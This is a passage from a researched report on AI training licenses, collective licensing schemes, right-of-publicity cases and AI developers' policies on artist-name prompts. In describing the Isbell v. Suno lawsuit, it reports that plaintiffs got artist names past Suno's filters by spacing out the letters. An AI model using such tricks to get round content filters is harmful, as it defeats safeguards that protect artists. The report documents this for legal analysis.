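An ordinary collecting society can license only the works that owners have entrusted to it. In the early 1960s, the Nordic countries developed extended collective licensing to cover other owners' works too. When a society represents a substantial number of the owners of some kind of work, the law extends its agreements to owners who never joined. The society must pay these owners on the same terms as its members, and many schemes let them withdraw their works. The society still negotiates the price with the customer, so the government does not have to set one.

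The National Library of Norway used a collective licensing agreement to put about 250,000 books online for readers in Norway, including nearly every book published there before 2001. The library could not realistically have found and asked each author or heir. Authors and publishers who objected could have their books removed.

But owners can't withdraw from a license they don't know about, and a collecting society may struggle to find people who never registered with it. European Union law therefore permits extended licenses only in well-defined areas where asking each owner would usually be too burdensome. AI training might qualify, but extending licenses to it is politically difficult. In November 2024 the Spanish government sought comments on a proposed extended license for training, then later withdrew the proposal.

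### How a singer can record someone else's song

The United States went further for cover versions, which are new recordings of existing songs. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the paper rolls that operated player pianos did not infringe the copyright in the songs. The next year Congress gave songwriters a right over these mechanical copies, but it worried that one manufacturer would buy up the rights and control the market. It therefore included a compulsory license, which lets people use a work on set terms whether or not its owner agrees. Once a songwriter had allowed one recording, anyone could make another for a royalty of two cents a copy.

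That price did not change until 1978. A panel of judges now sets it, and in 2025 a song of up to five minutes earned 12.7 cents for each CD or download sold. The license, now in Section 115 of the Copyright Act, covers only the composition, so a band must record its own version of the song.

Section 115 also lets a performer arrange a song "to conform it to the style or manner of interpretation" of the new performance, but not change its "basic melody or fundamental character". A punk band can play a country ballad fast and loud without asking, but it needs the owner's permission to write a new melody. The songwriter gets paid for an ordinary cover but can't stop it, even if she hates it.

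Under section 115, a cover artist pays a fixed fee for someone else's song but nothing for performing it in her own style. A name prompt puts someone else's style on a new picture, so section 115 offers little precedent for charging a small fixed fee for each picture in Greg Rutkowski's style. A cover also uses one identifiable song, and the label can count the copies it sells. Nobody has a comparable way to determine how much of a generated picture comes from Rutkowski.

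Compulsory licenses are also hard to remove once an industry depends on them. By the 1960s, this license had shaped the record business for half a century. Record companies of all sizes insisted on keeping it while Congress was revising copyright law that decade, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Some copyright owners who opposed it in principle hinted that they would settle for better terms.

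### Sweden's license for AI music

STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, was the first to sign a collective license with an AI music company, Songfox, a Stockholm startup that lets people make covers and AI-generated songs. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes an open framework under which AI companies can train on songs, and songwriters earn money both from the training and when people later use the output. Songfox must also use software from another company, Sureel, to estimate which songs influenced each output.

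AI companies pay a mix of license fees and shares of revenue, CDO Magazine reported, but the rates weren't in the announcement. STIM called the project a controlled test and deliberately limited the repertoire, so Songfox is licensed to use music from only some of the more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers STIM represents.

STIM's members voted in 2026 to create a separate category of AI rights, starting on June 1. According to STIM (2026), the society now manages these rights for every member who doesn't take them elsewhere. But a song is included in an AI license only if its creator actively approves that song. Members who approve no songs can still have STIM monitor their rights.

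Unlike the license a bar buys, this one lets a songwriter keep all her music out of AI training, or offer only a few old songs, even if she is happy for any bar to play it. The catalog is smaller as a result. If most members never get around to choosing, the license covers very little music, so few AI companies want it and the members who said yes earn less.

### GEMA's price and its lawsuits

GEMA's *Two components* sets out a license first offered in September 2024. The first component would give rights owners 30% of an AI music provider's net income, including subscriptions. If the provider earns little or nothing, a minimum payment applies, based on the amount of music generated. The second component covers later uses, such as playing the generated music in a shop, for which owners should receive at least as much as they would for music made by people.

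The license applies to companies that offer AI music in Germany, wherever they trained their models. If such a company had a hypothetical €10 million in net income, it would owe €3 million. Split equally among two million rights owners, that would be €1.50 each before any deductions. GEMA would not necessarily split it equally, but even a high percentage can produce small payments while the industry is small.

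GEMA names no customers in its description of the license. Since developers did not seek a license voluntarily, GEMA has tried to establish in court that they need one. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had stored and reproduced song lyrics by GEMA's members without permission. OpenAI appealed the ruling.

In the second case, GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 over six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". Suno accepted that it had trained on them. According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the similar outputs resulted mainly from GEMA's own prompts, that American fair use covered the training, and that a German court could not decide that question of American law.

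On July 31, 2026, the court largely sided with GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them inside the model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and producing the outputs. The judges spent about 30 pages on American fair use. They found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get them. They also compared the model to an MP3 file, which holds a usable copy of a song even though compression discards some of the sound. A British court had taken the opposite view of an image model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

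The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs, disclose what it had earned from them and pay damages. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*, the court had not yet set the amount, and GEMA could not yet enforce the judgment.

Both rulings strengthen GEMA's bargaining position considerably. But they concern recognizable lyrics and songs, and Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* ties the Suno ruling to works that a model reproduces in response to fairly simple prompts. A disco song that sounds like Boney M. but has a new melody and new words would raise a different question.

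Suno may also get its licenses elsewhere. *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced a new model trained only on licensed data. A developer that can license a large catalog directly from a company such as Warner Music Group needs a collecting society less, even if the society represents more people.

### Text and pictures in Britain

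Britain's main project covers text only. In April 2025 two societies, one for publishers (PLS) and one for authors (ALCS), agreed that the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) should develop a license for generative AI. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) says the license is meant for copyright owners who can't negotiate their own deals. The license covers training, fine-tuning and systems that look up licensed text while answering a question. The Australian society Copyright Agency (2026) told its members that publishers could start opting in around March 2026.

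The CLA presents the license as a complement to direct deals, and its public description gives neither a price nor a customer. Uptake seems to be at an early stage. *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (PLS, 2026) still described collective licensing as "a possible route". The same article put known revenue from licensing data to AI companies at $3.2 billion since 2023. If the collective license is only getting started, nearly all of that must have come from direct deals.

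A narrower license is already in use. Since May 2025 the CLA's ordinary business license has let employees put published works from participating publishers into prompts. The AI tool must not be trained on those prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*.

Illustrators and photographers have fewer options. The Art Newspaper (2025) reported that DACS, PICSEL and two other groups complained in October 2025 that AI companies had failed to engage with them. Image banks have made deals with AI companies, but Reema Selhi of DACS told a UK Parliament committee that these are content deals rather than copyright licenses. Such deals may give a developer access to an image bank's collection without creating a general license that an independent illustrator could join.

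### Would a bigger scheme work?

Other voluntary licenses exist, including one from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States. But a 2025 survey of EU governments found that collective licenses for AI training remain rare, and Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) explains why they may stay rare. Developers want broad coverage, while small creators often don't know about a scheme or have no time to join it. A society with an incomplete catalog also has little leverage over a developer that can license work directly from a major publisher.

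In Part 3 of its report, the U.S. Copyright Office was more hopeful and thought collective licensing could reduce millions of transactions to a manageable number. It recommended letting the market develop without government intervention. If the market failed for particular kinds of work, the Office preferred extended collective licensing to a compulsory license, because copyright owners could still withdraw and the terms could change with the technology. Several visual artists' groups had told the Office that an extended license might suit them.

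Technology companies doubted that any scheme could pay individuals a meaningful amount. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that anything more than a negligible payment per owner would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Hugging Face feared the "worst of both worlds", with fees high enough to shut out small developers but too low to help creators. Copyright owners answered that small royalties add up over time.

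At an invented price of $1 per picture, CLIP's 400 million training images would cost $400 million, and an illustrator who had made 50 of them would get $50. A fee that continued every year, or rose with the developer's revenue, would be worth more to her. The Copyright Office suggested that a share of revenue might also suit small developers, since they would not need much cash at the start.

Licensing societies also risk charging for uses that are already free. Viveca Still, a Finnish government lawyer, asks in *Licensing works for AI* (2026) whether Nordic societies follow EU rules when they sell licenses for uses that copyright exceptions allow. She thinks AI companies clearly need permission to include protected works in their output, but she considers the law on training less certain. Before they discuss a price, a society and a developer may therefore disagree about whether training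 requires a license.

### Where style falls outside the license

A collecting society can license Rutkowski's paintings but not his style, because it holds no right over style. If a developer paid the society for training, he would receive money because his pictures were in the repertoire. Unless the society also measured influence, another painter with the same number of pictures would get the same amount, even if users typed only Rutkowski's name in their prompts. If the developer left his paintings out entirely, users might still get something close to his style by describing it, and the developer would owe him nothing.

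A license also might not have satisfied Hollie Mengert, who said she would have refused. An extended license might have covered her pictures before she knew about it, and a compulsory one would have taken away her right to refuse. Part of the fee could have gone to her clients, such as Disney.

Visual artists would start from a weaker position than musicians. GEMA alone takes in more than €1 billion a year, many times what DACS and PICSEL collect together. Music brings in small, steady payments because stations and streaming services play the same songs repeatedly and can report what they played. An illustrator more often sells a picture once, for a single fee. Copies then spread online without her name, and no register connects most of them to her.

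The existing British schemes mostly avoid this problem by asking artists where their work has appeared. DACS pays them through a collective scheme called Payback (DACS, 2025). EPUK explains that artists qualify by showing, for example, that a British book or magazine has published their work. That is a reasonable way to share photocopying fees, but it would suit AI training poorly, because Rutkowski's influence on Stable Diffusion came largely from well-labeled pictures on ArtStation, and an artist who had published only there might not qualify.

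Members also fight over how to share the money. VG Wort, the German society for writers, used to give publishers a fixed share of certain fees, often as much as half. The author Martin Vogel sued, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the society could not do this automatically. A reform in 2021 gave publishers a share again. Members would have similar arguments over AI fees, because equal payments would favor hobbyists, payments per picture would favor people who upload the most, and payments based on past earnings would favor artists who are already successful.

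In November 2026 the German government proposed a scheme that comes closer to addressing artists' complaints. AI companies would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work, and collecting societies would distribute the money, Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*. Only copyright owners who let developers train on their works for free would qualify for payment. The others could still negotiate their own licenses, as Warner and Universal have done, but an illustrator would need to find a developer willing to negotiate with her.

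## When does imitating a style become using a person's identity?

Copyright and licensing give artists little control over imitations of their style. But Bette Midler and Tom Waits both won money from advertisers that hired other singers to imitate their voices, even though the advertisers had copied none of their recordings. They relied on the right of publicity, which protects a person's identity. People also recognize artists by their style, so artists and developers now disagree about whether the same right applies to a model that imitates that style.

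### What an artist has to prove

The details vary from state to state. In California, where many of the leading cases began, a person can sue under the common law, meaning rules that judges have developed case by case. The person has to prove four things:

1. The defendant used the person's identity.
2. The use was to the defendant's advantage, commercially or otherwise.
3. The person did not consent.
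4. The use caused the person harm.

California also has a statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, that protects a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness against knowing use on products or in advertising.

The right of publicity belongs to the person, even if someone else owns the work. Disney may own a picture that Hollie Mengert drew, but that doesn't entitle Disney to sell things with her name. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is the main limit on this right. A newspaper can report on Mengert without her permission, and a critic can name her in a bad review.

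### Two singers who refused to do commercials

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, planned a series of television commercials with hit songs of the 1970s. It asked the original singers first, but Bette Midler's manager said she wasn't interested. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance". Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

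The agency had licensed the song, and it used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The trial judge compared its conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Judge John Noonan agreed that section 3344 didn't help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, but he thought the common law was broader. In an earlier case, a cigarette company had shown the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car in a commercial. His face was not visible, but some viewers recognized the car's markings, and the court let him sue. Noonan reasoned that a voice is more personal than a car, and that the agency's decision to hire an imitator suggested Midler's voice was valuable to it.

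At the trial that followed, company officials admitted that they had told Hedwig to imitate Midler, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The jury awarded Midler $400,000.

Tom Waits's case was worse for the advertiser. Judge Boochever (1992) recounts in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* that the agency Tracy-Locke based a Doritos radio commercial on "Step Right Up", a song in which Waits mocks sales pitches. The agency first tried a singer with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives didn't like the result. It then found Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent more than ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job.

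Waits had said publicly that musicians should not do commercials. The producer knew this because he had once offered Waits a Diet Coke commercial and, as he told Carter, "you never heard anybody say no so fast in your life." As a precaution, the producer recorded a second version with a different singer. On the day of release, a lawyer advised the agency that a singer's style is not protected. The agency had told the lawyer only that the commercial had the same feeling as Waits's music, not that the singer sounded like Waits. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version, and more than 250 stations played it.

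The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for distress, and $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and future publicity value. It added $2 million in punitive damages, because the agency had known about the Midler ruling and gone ahead anyway. The appeals court removed a separate $100,000 award for false endorsement because it duplicated the other damages, and upheld the rest.

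More than half of Waits's compensation was for distress. He had spent days phoning friends to say that he was not the singer, and the commercial made him look like a hypocrite. Mengert had a similar complaint about seeing her name on a tool she had rejected, and it also had little to do with lost sales.

### What imitators may still do

Neither ruling bans sounding like someone else. Noonan limited his ruling to deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, so it doesn't cover someone who naturally sounds like Midler. He added that not every vocal imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. Musicians can still record soundalikes under Section 114(b).

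A song doesn't become part of its singer's identity. Nancy Sinatra sued Goodyear over a commercial that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" and singers who allegedly imitated her. She lost because her claim rested on the song and its arrangement, which Goodyear had licensed.

The difference between voice and style was central to the Waits trial. Frito-Lay admitted copying Waits's style and wanted the judge to explain to the jury in detail that this was allowed. The judge declined, but he told the jurors that the imitation had to be good enough to make people familiar with Waits's voice believe he was the singer. Merely reminding them of him was not enough. Waits's own lawyer agreed that style was free to copy.

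If courts applied this standard to generated music, most songs "in the style of" a singer would be lawful. A song would be unlawful only if listeners mistook the voice for the singer's and someone had used the song to sell something.

An artist can meet the fame requirement without being a superstar. Frito-Lay argued that Waits was known only to insiders and a small group of loyal fans, but the court said that lesser fame could reduce the damages rather than rule out protection. The jury still had to find that a large number of people over a fairly large area knew his voice. An illustrator whom art directors admire but the public has never heard of might fail an equivalent test.

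### How far does identity extend beyond name and voice?

Vanna White turned letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the show's, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." The joke was that Samsung's products would still be around when a robot had replaced her. The trial judge ruled for Samsung because it had not used White's name, voice, signature or likeness.

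The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Alfred Goodwin and one colleague held that White could sue under the common law because the advertisement evoked her identity. They reasoned that advertisers could otherwise exploit celebrities without using anything on the statute's list. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski (1993) wrote a dissent that has become better known than the ruling. He argued that White now had a right over anything that reminded people of her. In his view, the game board identified her, not the wig and gown, which millions of women could have worn. Without the board nobody would have thought of White, and with it even a monkey in a wig would have brought her to mind. He concluded that the court had given her a right over "what she does for a living". He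 added that creators always build on earlier work, and he listed the freedom to make soundalike recordings among the limits that keep intellectual property tolerable.

Kozinski's objection is even stronger for style. Greg Rutkowski paints misty scenes with dragons for a living. If it were unlawful to sell anything that evoked him, he could object to work by many other fantasy painters. The Ninth Circuit has not gone that far, and its rulings on evoking a person have been inconsistent. A week after it decided that Samsung could be liable for evoking White, it approved the jury instruction in the Waits case that reminding listeners of him was not enough for liability.

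California's highest court later gave artists a defense. The company that owned the Three Stooges' publicity rights had sued Gary Saderup for selling prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the comedians. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), Justice Stanley Mosk wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment protects a work if the artist has transformed the likeness into something more than an imitation. Saderup lost because his drawing was skillful but literal. Mosk suggested that Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might be protected because Warhol used distortion and context to comment on fame.

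Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the California Supreme Court applied this test to comic books whose half-human, half-worm villains resembled the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, and the publisher won. An artist can also win by showing that the work's value doesn't come primarily from the celebrity's fame, according to a passage from Mosk's opinion quoted in the *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2003).

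This transformative-use test applies to pictures and other imitations of people. A castle in Rutkowski's style contains no likeness of him to transform. The test matters more for voices. If a model puts an exact copy of Jason Isbell's voice into a song he never wrote, a developer could argue that the new song transforms the voice.

But *Trademark Law*, a casebook by Beebe (2016), pairs *White* with a case that suggests otherwise. Electronic Arts put realistic versions of college football players into a video game, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2013 that this was not transformative. The game still showed the players doing what had made them famous, and letting users alter them did not change the result. An AI clone of a country singer singing country music would be in much the same position.

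### What the newer laws cover

Frito-Lay's agency had to audition several singers before it found Carter. A model can now imitate a voice convincingly in seconds, and legislators have responded with laws on digital replicas.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 was an early law expressly prohibiting commercial use of a cloned voice or likeness, according to D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI*. It protects an identifiable voice even when the voice is simulated, with or without AI. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the act over a football commercial, alleging that an agency hired a human tribute singer to sound as close to Cash as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). The allegations closely resemble the facts of *Midler*, except that Cash is dead.

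| Law | What it covers | Style? | Are toolmakers liable? | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Name, photograph, likeness, and real or simulated voice | No | Yes, if the tool's primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission | News, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
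| NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025 | Highly realistic digital replicas of a voice or appearance | No | Yes, if the tool is designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of particular people | News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody |
| California's replica laws, in force since January 2025 | Replicas of dead performers, and vague contract terms about replicas of living ones | No | Not specifically; the law on dead performers applies to people who make or distribute a replica | News, documentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses |
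| New York's publicity and replica laws, in force | Living people's names, pictures and voices in advertising and trade, and replicas of dead performers | No | No specific rule, but a court has let voice actors sue a company that sold clones | News and public-interest uses; parody, satire and commentary for dead performers |
| Denmark's likeness law, proposed in 2025 with a planned start in March 2026 | Realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice, and of artists' performances | No | The proposal is aimed at people who share imitations, not at toolmakers | Parody, satire, caricature, pastiche and social criticism |

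None of these laws gives artists a right over style as such, which matches the U.S. Copyright Office's advice to Congress. The Danish proposal may come closest, because a realistic imitation of a musician's performance captures how the musician plays as well as who is playing. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, but only invented ones who are not recognizable as any real performer.

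The conditions on toolmakers matter because someone who distributes a model trained only to produce one singer's voice without permission would have trouble denying its purpose, whereas most users of a general music generator may never ask for anyone in particular.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) suggests that older laws can also apply to toolmakers. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr. They say the buyers promised to use the recordings only for research and test scripts. Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated speech, then allegedly offered clones of the actors' voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

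Judge J. Paul Oetken let the actors pursue claims under New York's publicity statute and its consumer protection laws. He dismissed their claim that the clones infringed copyright, because copyright doesn't forbid imitating the sound of a recording. Under the ruling, a voice can identify someone under New York's statute even if the company never uses the person's name. But Lovo allegedly built each clone from one actor's recordings and offered it as a separate product. Such a clone is easier to connect to a person than what a general model produces when a user types a name.

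### Isbell v. Suno

On August 31, 2026, Jason Isbell, David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued Suno in federal court in Boston. They make no copyright claim. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, their 17 counts rely on state and territorial publicity laws and on an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting voiceprints. There is no federal right of publicity, so they had to invoke the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico.

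The musicians argue in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Suno made each artist's name a "retrieval key". They allege that Suno paired recordings with the performers' names during training, so that its model learned which vocal and instrumental traits go with each name. Typing a name then calls up those traits. A streaming service uses musicians' names to find their own work, but the musicians say Suno uses the names to operate its own product. They say their claim is about what Suno built, not what any user did with it.

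To support this, the musicians' side typed only artists' names into Suno. Isbell's name produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell". Calle's produced two Latin jazz songs called "Ed Calle", with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees. Buddy Guy's produced a slow Chicago blues in a voice that the musicians' side says resembles his. Michael Jackson's name, typed with a space between each letter, produced a 1980s-style dance song about a moonwalk, illustrated with a white glove. Tom Waits's name, spaced the same way, produced gravelly singing that Suno's software described as "half-sung, half-growled".

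Some of these examples are much stronger than others. The song for Carly Simon came with the description "1970s soft rock singer-songwriter", which would fit dozens of people. The titles suggest that some of what the musicians attribute to identity is just a pattern the model repeats across artists. Isbell got "Paper Bell", Taylor Swift got "Paper Crown", and the jazz composer Maria Schneider's orchestra got "Paper Kite Suite" and "Paper Swans".

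The white glove is better evidence that the system recognized Michael Jackson. But the glove is so well known that a language model could have included it when writing the lyrics, and it doesn't show whether the singing sounds like his. The alleged vocal resemblances to Guy and Waits matter most. Researchers could check them by asking listeners in a blind test to name the singer, using songs made from plain genre descriptions for comparison.

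The musicians concede that Suno's songs can fall short of "the true talent" they evoke. That would hurt their case under the jury instruction in the Waits trial, which required listeners to believe that they were hearing Waits. This is probably why the musicians cite *White*, in which nobody could have mistaken Samsung's robot for Vanna White. Their case may therefore depend on the reading of publicity law that Kozinski attacked.

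One demonstration comes much closer to *Midler*. Suno lets paying subscribers save a voice for reuse. The musicians' side saved the vocals from a song generated with the name of the country group The Chicks, then used the saved voice to sing "Have you driven a Ford lately". Ford's agency needed a trained backup singer to get something similar in 1985. No advertiser has been shown to have used Suno this way.

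Suno says that it doesn't use artists' names as a category of training data and that its filters block them. The musicians allege that some names get past the filters and that others do when typed with spaces between the letters. When the filter catches "taylor swift", Suno suggests "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop" instead. The musicians take this as proof that the system can identify the artist. The suggestions show that some part of the software recognizes the name, but a simple list matching names to genres could produce them even if the music model had never learned the name.

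After the suit, a Suno spokesperson said the company exists to help people create original music, "not to trade on anyone's name", and defended its protections. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) calls the musicians' arguments novel and leaves open whether they are legally or technically sound.

### Where the complaint meets style

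The musicians say explicitly that they do not own any "genre, style, or musical idea", and that anyone, human or machine, may make Americana or blues. But they also argue that an instrumentalist's or composer's "recognizable musical persona" identifies the person as surely as a voice does. For a guitarist, the identifying traits they list are tone, timing, vibrato and phrasing. For Schneider, who leads an orchestra and composes for it, the *Class Action Complaint* lists rich harmonies, spacious arrangements and bass clarinet lines.

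Those features are hard to distinguish from her style. The musicians' best answer is that other people may write spacious orchestral jazz, but Suno may not sell the ability to get it by typing "Maria Schneider Orchestra". On that theory, a user could lawfully get the same song by describing the music without naming her. Schneider would gain control over commercial use of her name, which has some value, but not over music that sounds like hers.

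The musicians also want to remove the fame requirement. They argue that if a name works in Suno's product, that alone shows the identity has commercial value, even if it belongs to a session player whom only collectors know. Removing the requirement would help obscure artists a great deal, but it would also protect nearly everyone whose name appears in the training data. That protection would be much broader than what the court decided for Midler or Waits.

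### The Presley estate's suit

Elvis Presley's estate and the companies that hold his music rights sued Suno in a California federal court on November 6, 2026. Presley's rights holders had sued Anthropic about two weeks earlier, according to Schwarzkopp's *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno* (2026). The owners of Eminem's music rights brought a separate case, and both groups want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

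Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that the Presley side accuses Suno of violating the ELVIS Act and infringing copyright, and that it submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. It wants damages and an order requiring Suno to stop infringing and destroy unauthorized copies, including those in training datasets. Suno replied that it doesn't allow prompts for particular artists' names or songs, screens uploaded audio and lyrics, and is still strengthening its safeguards.

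Isbell and his fellow plaintiffs ask the court to treat identity as separate from copyright. The Presley side controls both kinds of rights, so it can challenge the same song as an imitation of his voice and as a copy of his music. That makes its case easier to win but possibly less useful to other artists, since a ruling based on copied recordings would do little for a musician whose label owns the recordings. Under the ELVIS Act, Suno could argue that imitating particular people is not the primary purpose of its tool. The Presley side might not have to prove that purpose if it can show that Suno itself made Presley's voice available to the public.

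### Do painters and writers have an identity to protect?

Rutkowski's name is the only part of his identity that publicity law plainly covers, because he isn't known for his voice and most people who like his paintings of dragons wouldn't recognize his face. Whether a company is using his identity therefore depends largely on how it uses his name.

An artist would have the strongest claim against a developer that used the artist's name in its advertising. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Judge William Orrick dismissed the artists' right-of-publicity claims in October 2023 because they had not given facts showing that the companies used their particular names to advertise or sell anything. The artists later had more success with a false endorsement claim, based on a list of artists that Midjourney's chief executive had promoted.

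Naming a product after an artist is a closer case. Ogbogu Kalu named his model after Hollie Mengert, and people who saw it could have thought she was involved. He gave the model away, so section 3344 might not apply, although the common law also covers noncommercial advantages. Renaming the model removed much of the problem, even though it still generated the same kind of images.

The artist's claim is weakest when a user types the artist's name privately. Art directors have long asked illustrators for something "like" another artist's work, and it would be strange to say that an illustrator who understood the reference had used that artist's identity. The buyer of the finished picture may never learn whose name was in the prompt. *Isbell* could strengthen the artist's claim. If a court accepts that a name which triggers learned traits is part of the product, painters could make nearly the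 same argument against image generators.

Motschenbacher's car suggests that visual details can sometimes identify a person without a name, so a painter's style might too. Suppose a game publisher asks Rutkowski to paint a cover, he refuses, and the publisher generates one so convincing that fans think he painted it. Morally, this is hard to distinguish from what happened to Midler. The publisher would have a weak defense in saying that brushwork is learned while a voice comes from the body, because Carter had also learned to sing like Waits.

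But a court would probably reject a claim like Midler's from Rutkowski because it would conflict with federal copyright law. Noonan let Midler's claim survive that law partly because a voice is not "fixed" in any medium, so copyright doesn't cover it, whereas it does cover paintings, which are fixed. A state-law right to stop pictures that look like Rutkowski's would come close to the copyright in style that federal law withholds.

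Recognition is also less reliable for pictures than for voices. Friends know each other's voices after a few words on the phone, as Noonan observed, but Frochte's measurements suggest that a style may point to several painters. Rutkowski would need evidence that buyers believed the cover was his. With it, he could argue that the publisher had deceived them, without claiming any right over how he paints.

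Consumers can sometimes sue over that kind of deception themselves. A Michael Jackson fan alleged that an impersonator had sung several songs on an album Sony released after Jackson's death. California's Supreme Court held that Sony's statements about who was singing could violate consumer protection law, according to the D.C. Bar.

For writers, "voice" is only a metaphor. Arguing against White, Kozinski pointed out that nobody may publish unauthorized copies of Scott Turow's *Presumed Innocent*, but anyone may write about an idealistic prosecutor on trial for a crime he didn't commit, even if it reminds readers of Turow. The fine-tuned models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested can imitate an author's sentences much more closely than that. Still, if a publisher released a generated novel under an invented name, and the prose sounded just like Margaret Atwood's, it would not be using anything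 of hers that publicity law clearly protects. If it advertised the book as "the new Atwood", she could sue over the advertising, but she would probably still have no publicity claim over the prose.

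## What do developers refuse, and what do refusals achieve?

The law doesn't restrict most prompts that name an artist, so the company that runs a model usually decides whether to comply. Companies' rules differ, and one company may treat pictures and prose differently. In 2025 OpenAI said its image generator would refuse to make a picture in a living illustrator's style, while its language models would readily write a passage in a living novelist's style.

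### The rules by product

OpenAI's clearest rule on images is in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published on March 25, when ChatGPT got a new image generator. A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and safeguards. Under the rule, ChatGPT refuses when a user asks for an image in the style of a living artist. OpenAI had earlier chosen a milder approach for video. The first system card for its video generator Sora, from December 2024, says that software would rewrite a prompt asking for a living artist's style. That card predates Sora's consent rules.

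Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, dated June 11, 2026, is stricter. People who submit AI-generated pictures for sale on Adobe Stock may not use any artist's name in the prompt, title or keywords, and the policy makes no exception for dead artists. It also bans phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by". Adobe kept these rules in a version dated September 2, 2026. The rules apply to what people sell on Adobe Stock, not to what Adobe's own generator, Firefly, produces.

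Suno has blocked musicians' names in prompts since at least July 2024. In *Beyond Imitation*, Taylor (2024) describes wanting a song like Taylor Swift's for a four-year-old and having to ask for "contemporary country pop" with a female singer instead. Suno still says it blocks names, but the musicians suing it allege that some get through.

Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy and Midjourney's 2024 terms of service ban intellectual property violations in general. These bans don't clearly cover style, which mostly isn't anyone's intellectual property. Su and colleagues found artists' names in about a quarter of the Midjourney prompts they sampled.

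OpenAI's rules for text are in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant should respect creators and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. The two examples given are requests for song lyrics and for a way around a news site's paywall, and neither involves style. OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026, but the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't concern creators' rights.

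| Product | Source and date | Treatment of a living artist's name |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, images | OpenAI's statements, spring 2025 | Refusal for an individual, but not for a studio |
| Sora, video | OpenAI's system card, December 2024 | Software rewrites the prompt |
| ChatGPT, text | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | No specific rule on style |
| Adobe Stock, images for sale | Adobe's policy, June 2026 | Sellers may not use it |
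| Suno, music | Company statements, 2026 | A filter blocks it and suggests genres |
| Google's generative models | Prohibited use policy, December 2024 | General ban on violating intellectual property rights |
| Midjourney, images | Terms of service, 2024 | General ban on violating intellectual property rights |

In practice, language models do imitate living writers, as they did for Chakrabarty and colleagues. It is hard to argue that prose imitations do less harm and should therefore be treated differently, since the fine-tuned models in that experiment beat trained writers.

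History may explain the difference better. Illustrators protested early and loudly, and people have always used writers' names when talking about prose. Taylor predicted in 2024 that bans on names would spread to text, but thought language model companies would find them harder to impose.

### Where OpenAI drew the line

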